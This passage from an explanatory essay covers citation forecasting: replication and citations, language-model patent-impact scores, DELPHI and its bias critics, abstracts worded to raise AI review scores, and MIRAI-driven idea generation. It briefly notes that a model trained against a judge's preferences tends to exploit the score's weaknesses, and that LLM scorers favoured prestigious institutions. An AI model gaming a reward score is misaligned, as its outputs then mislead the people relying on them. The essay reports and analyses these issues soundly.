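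A blog post with the same title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), corrects the press release, which had misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". The post also supports reader Carol Ting's objection that one nonsignificant replication doesn't show that the original finding was false. How many findings fail depends heavily on the test. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), thirteen ways of judging replications gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

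The citation gap also depends on the sample. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers failed to replicate, so one or two famous papers could account for much of it. In psychology alone, it was small and not statistically significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* likewise concludes that citations in psychology do not predict whether a finding will replicate.

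Researchers also disagree about whether a failed replication reduces later citations. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that the failure lowered a paper's yearly citations by 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8, and that the effect grew with time. But they had no comparison group of papers that replicated. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, adjusted for the papers' age, yearly citations fell by about nine after the replication projects came out, and by nearly as much for papers that had replicated. The failures may therefore not have caused all of the 14% drop. In economics, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found that critical comments in the *American Economic Review* had no effect on the original papers' citations, even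 when they identified serious problems.

These studies show that a high citation count is weak evidence that a result will hold up, though they don't establish that unreliable papers generally attract more citations. A funder who wants reliable findings needs a separate estimate of reliability, and the betting results suggest that experts can provide one.

### Patents and policy documents

A funder interested in new technology could forecast a paper's citations in patents rather than in other papers. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, tested this on 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015. They gave three language models each paper's title and abstract, along with details such as its authors and funding, and asked for several scores. The most successful score was GPT-5-mini's rating,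 from 0 to 100, of the paper's technological impact ten years after publication.

The rank correlation between this score and patent citations was 0.49 for pharmacology papers and 0.47 for physics and astronomy, but only 0.11 for social sciences and 0.06 for business. Patents sometimes cite papers just for background. One historical essay on Leeuwenhoek's "little animals" had ten patent citations, which no model could be expected to predict from its contents. For field averages, the rank correlation was 0.90, so the scores are more useful for comparing fields than for judging single papers. They also work as a first filter, since papers with high scores were up to 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to have a high patent impact.

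All of these papers were at least ten years old, and Tao and colleagues warn that the models may already have contained information about which ones led to important technologies. The test therefore doesn't show that the models could do this for new papers. Patent citations are also a flawed measure. Some industries patent little, patent examiners add references according to their own habits, and a company can use a paper without citing it.

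Citations in policy documents, such as clinical guidelines and government reports, would be a natural target for a charity that wants to change medical practice. These citations may mislead in a similar way, because officials can cite a paper to support a decision they have already made.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Using a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Papers that happened to be listed first in an email were later cited more, and a service that recommends papers with high forecasts would probably increase their citations too.

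Suppose a tool promotes 100 of 1,000 equally good papers, each of which would get 10 citations without promotion and 13 with it. The tool will seem to have predicted success even if it chose the 100 at random. If its developers then retrain it on these citation counts, it will favor papers with whatever traits the promoted ones happened to share, and promote more of them.

The developers could measure this by leaving a random tenth of the selected papers unpromoted. If those papers also get 13 citations, the tool can predict citations, but if they get 10, the promotion caused the whole difference. Funding is harder to test this way. Its effect is probably larger, because a grant pays for follow-up studies that cite the original paper.

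### Past advantage and the dispute over DELPHI

Forecasts based on an author's record can preserve an advantage that began as luck. For example, two groups of researchers might be equally able, but by chance the first group's past papers average 12 citations and the second group's average 8. If nobody acts on these records, both groups' new papers will average 10 and the gap between their records will gradually close. If a funder supports only the first group, and the money raises its new papers' average to 13, the gap will last and the results will appear to confirm the forecast.

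The h-index formula worked worst for the people with the shortest records, who also have the most to lose. Removing author history doesn't solve the problem if the model's input still shows where a paper comes from. In an experiment by Howell and colleagues (2025), described in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, a ChatGPT model gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores when they carried the names of less prestigious institutions. In the test of *LLM4Impact* on altered papers, changing the venue affected the citation forecast most.

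These concerns became public in 2021, when James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a system called DELPHI for finding important biotechnology papers early. According to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021), it was trained on almost 1.7 million papers, using 29 features such as authorship, journal, citations and research networks. It predicted which papers would be in the top 5% five years after publication, ranked by how central they were in the network of publications after adjusting for age. MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* reports that Weis and Jacobson wanted governments, philanthropies and venture capital firms to use it to find promising work that would otherwise go unfunded.

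In a test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 biotechnologies that experts considered seminal, but all 20 were successes, so a model that flagged every paper would have found them all. The rate of false positives is more informative. Weis and Jacobson reported that choosing papers by their citations after two years gave about 40% false positives, and that DELPHI halved this rate. They also published a list of 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5% by 2023. Anyone can check these forecasts, but the publicity may have brought some of the papers extra readers.

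Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* collected criticism of DELPHI from Twitter. Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford quoted the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Daniel Koch of King's College London objected that DELPHI still defined impact mostly by citations, so it would optimise "scientific self-reference". Andreas Bender, who directs an innovation campus in Berlin, expected it to carry existing academic biases into the future. Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo did not want software like this to analyse a "clearly Hispanic-sounding female name" when deciding on funding.

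A model can pass on such a bias even if names are not among its inputs. If colleagues have undervalued someone's work, that person will have fewer citations and weaker connections, and DELPHI measures things of this kind. Weis acknowledged the risk and warned against models that learn only from the h-index, author citation counts or affiliation. Weis and Jacobson also argued that DELPHI would be less biased than simpler measures and harder to manipulate. That may be true if a funder uses it in place of impact factors, but it is much less likely if the funder uses it instead of reading proposals.

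Past success may also be a poor guide to new kinds of research. Brey raises this objection to a newer system that tracks the impact of grants, papers and patents, in University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Philip Brey interviewed about ethics of new AI tool* (2025). Funders who use it to support whatever had impact before might avoid work that breaks with historical patterns.

### Writing abstracts for the model

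Authors can change their abstracts more easily than their record. In October 2026, Kousha and Thelwall published a study of 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to REF 2021, the UK's national research assessment. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT gives higher quality scores to articles whose abstracts describe the research as new.

They first extracted about 30,000 common three-word phrases from the abstracts. A small language model picked out 810 that might signal a claim of novelty, and the two researchers kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "a novel approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of these phrases. Several ChatGPT models then scored each article from its title and abstract, using the assessment's scale from 1 to 4.

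Abstracts with novelty phrases scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on average in all four broad subject groups. Most of the difference was in originality. In health and life sciences, the gap was 0.116 for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. In 33 of the 34 narrower subject groups, ChatGPT also ranked articles with these phrases higher than one would expect from their department's average expert score.

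None of this shows that the phrases caused the higher scores. An article that claims to be the first of its kind may really be the first, and a model that scores originality should then rate it higher. Longer abstracts are also more likely to contain one of the phrases, and they may get higher scores for other reasons. The comparison with experts is weak too, because the assessment had deleted its scores for individual articles, leaving only departmental averages.

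Experiments that change only the wording give better evidence of cause. The same article describes one in which M. Li and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions to sound more assertive or more cautious about their novelty. Five AI reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher and the cautious versions lower, though the effect varied between models.

All of these were quality ratings, and citation forecasts may respond differently. Authors can easily find out, because Li and Jacobson have put the citation model from *MIRAI* on a public website. Anyone can try several versions of an abstract and submit the one with the highest forecast.

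A cue becomes less informative as more authors learn to include it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers are strong, and that half of the strong papers and a tenth of the others make bold claims. Of the 140 bold papers, 50 are strong, or 36%. Once every paper makes bold claims, only 10% of the bold papers are strong, and the claims no longer help identify them. A model trained on the older papers will still score papers higher for making bold claims.

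### Choosing and generating research ideas

Some systems now apply citation forecasts to research that nobody has done yet. *MIRAI*, which Jacobson developed with Alex Li and released in June 2026, forecasts a paper's impact from its title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations after five years. The correlation for PageRank scores was 0.47.

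Li and Jacobson also use these forecasts to generate ideas. Their program picks an older paper from the top 1% of its field by PageRank and a 2026 paper that *MIRAI* places in the top 5% of the same field. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 combines the two into a title and abstract for a new study. The program produces 32 proposals and keeps the one with the highest forecast.

For comparison, Li and Jacobson built a version in which Claude made the selections and another with no selection, which used a random recent paper and wrote a single proposal. In 300 trials, they had GPT-5.4 compare the results without telling it which version had produced them. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie.

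| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIRAI* selection against no selection | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Claude selection against no selection | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| *MIRAI* selection against Claude selection | 22% | 62% | 16% |

Selecting with *MIRAI* raised the judge's rating of significance by 0.82 points out of 10 and clarity by 0.24, but made no measurable difference to novelty or technical soundness. This makes sense for a model trained on citations, because papers on important subjects are often cited whether or not the study is sound. Claude's selections scored higher on all four criteria. As Li and Jacobson point out, that may be partly because Claude and the judge are both language models with similar preferences.

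The test did not measure whether the ideas were good in practice. Human experts did not rate them and nobody carried them out, so there are no citations to count. The forecasts for the winning proposals are also likely to be too high, because the highest of 32 scores is partly due to luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 32 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later success, the chosen proposal will on average be only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in actual success. Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 because with a larger number, a proposal would be more likely to win because of quirks in the model.

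This design could also make *MIRAI*'s forecasts come true. A study that combines two papers will normally cite both. Suppose a field has 500 recent papers in the predicted top 5%, and researchers publish 1,000 studies based on the program's ideas. Each of the 500 papers would gain two citations on average, while papers with lower forecasts would gain none from these studies. The older papers, which already have prominent citations, would gain more too.

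Tong and colleagues' model for judging pairs of papers has a similar use, and OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605* is a small public version of it. The researchers also used the judge's preferences as a reward to train another model to propose research ideas. Training a model against a score is more likely to exploit the score's weaknesses than choosing among 32 proposals is, since the model can learn over thousands of attempts what the judge rates highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the proposed ideas experimentally.

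### When citing itself changes

Even if nobody acted on forecasts, models trained on old papers would become less accurate as citing habits changed. These habits change partly because the literature is growing. Li and Jacobson report that arXiv received a record 30,045 papers in March 2026. It took eight years to grow from one million papers to two million, and four more to reach three million. The number of articles in the Nature Index, which covers research articles in the natural and health sciences, rose by 16.1% in 2024.

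As the literature grows, an older paper can appear in more reference lists. Suppose every new paper cites 20 papers from the previous five years, four from each year. If the literature grows by 4% a year, the average paper will receive 22.5 citations in its first five years. If it grows by 16% a year, the average will be 31.9, even though each new paper still cites 20 others. A model trained on the slower period would underestimate citations in the faster one by about 30%.

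Because some subjects grow much faster than others, the increase differs between papers and can make the forecasts rank them incorrectly. *MIRAI*'s rankings were about equally accurate for papers from each year up to 2019, but became less accurate for papers from 2020 to 2023. Li and Jacobson attribute this to the rapid growth of computer science on arXiv, which left physics and mathematics with a smaller share. Accuracy within computer science stayed steady, so the decline came mostly from the other two fields.

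Papers written with language models could add to the problem. Li and Jacobson cite reports of a surge in formulaic, low-quality papers based on public datasets. If many such papers use the same few datasets and cite the same sources, those sources will gain citations without becoming more useful to anyone else.

Language models may also influence which papers authors cite. A model that suggests references from memory will probably favour works that appear often in its training text, which would strengthen cumulative advantage. A search tool that compares the content of papers could instead help obscure papers. If citations become more common overall, a forecaster can rescale the forecasts using recent counts. But if different kinds of paper start to attract citations, the forecasting model needs new examples, which take five years to collect when it predicts five-year citation counts.
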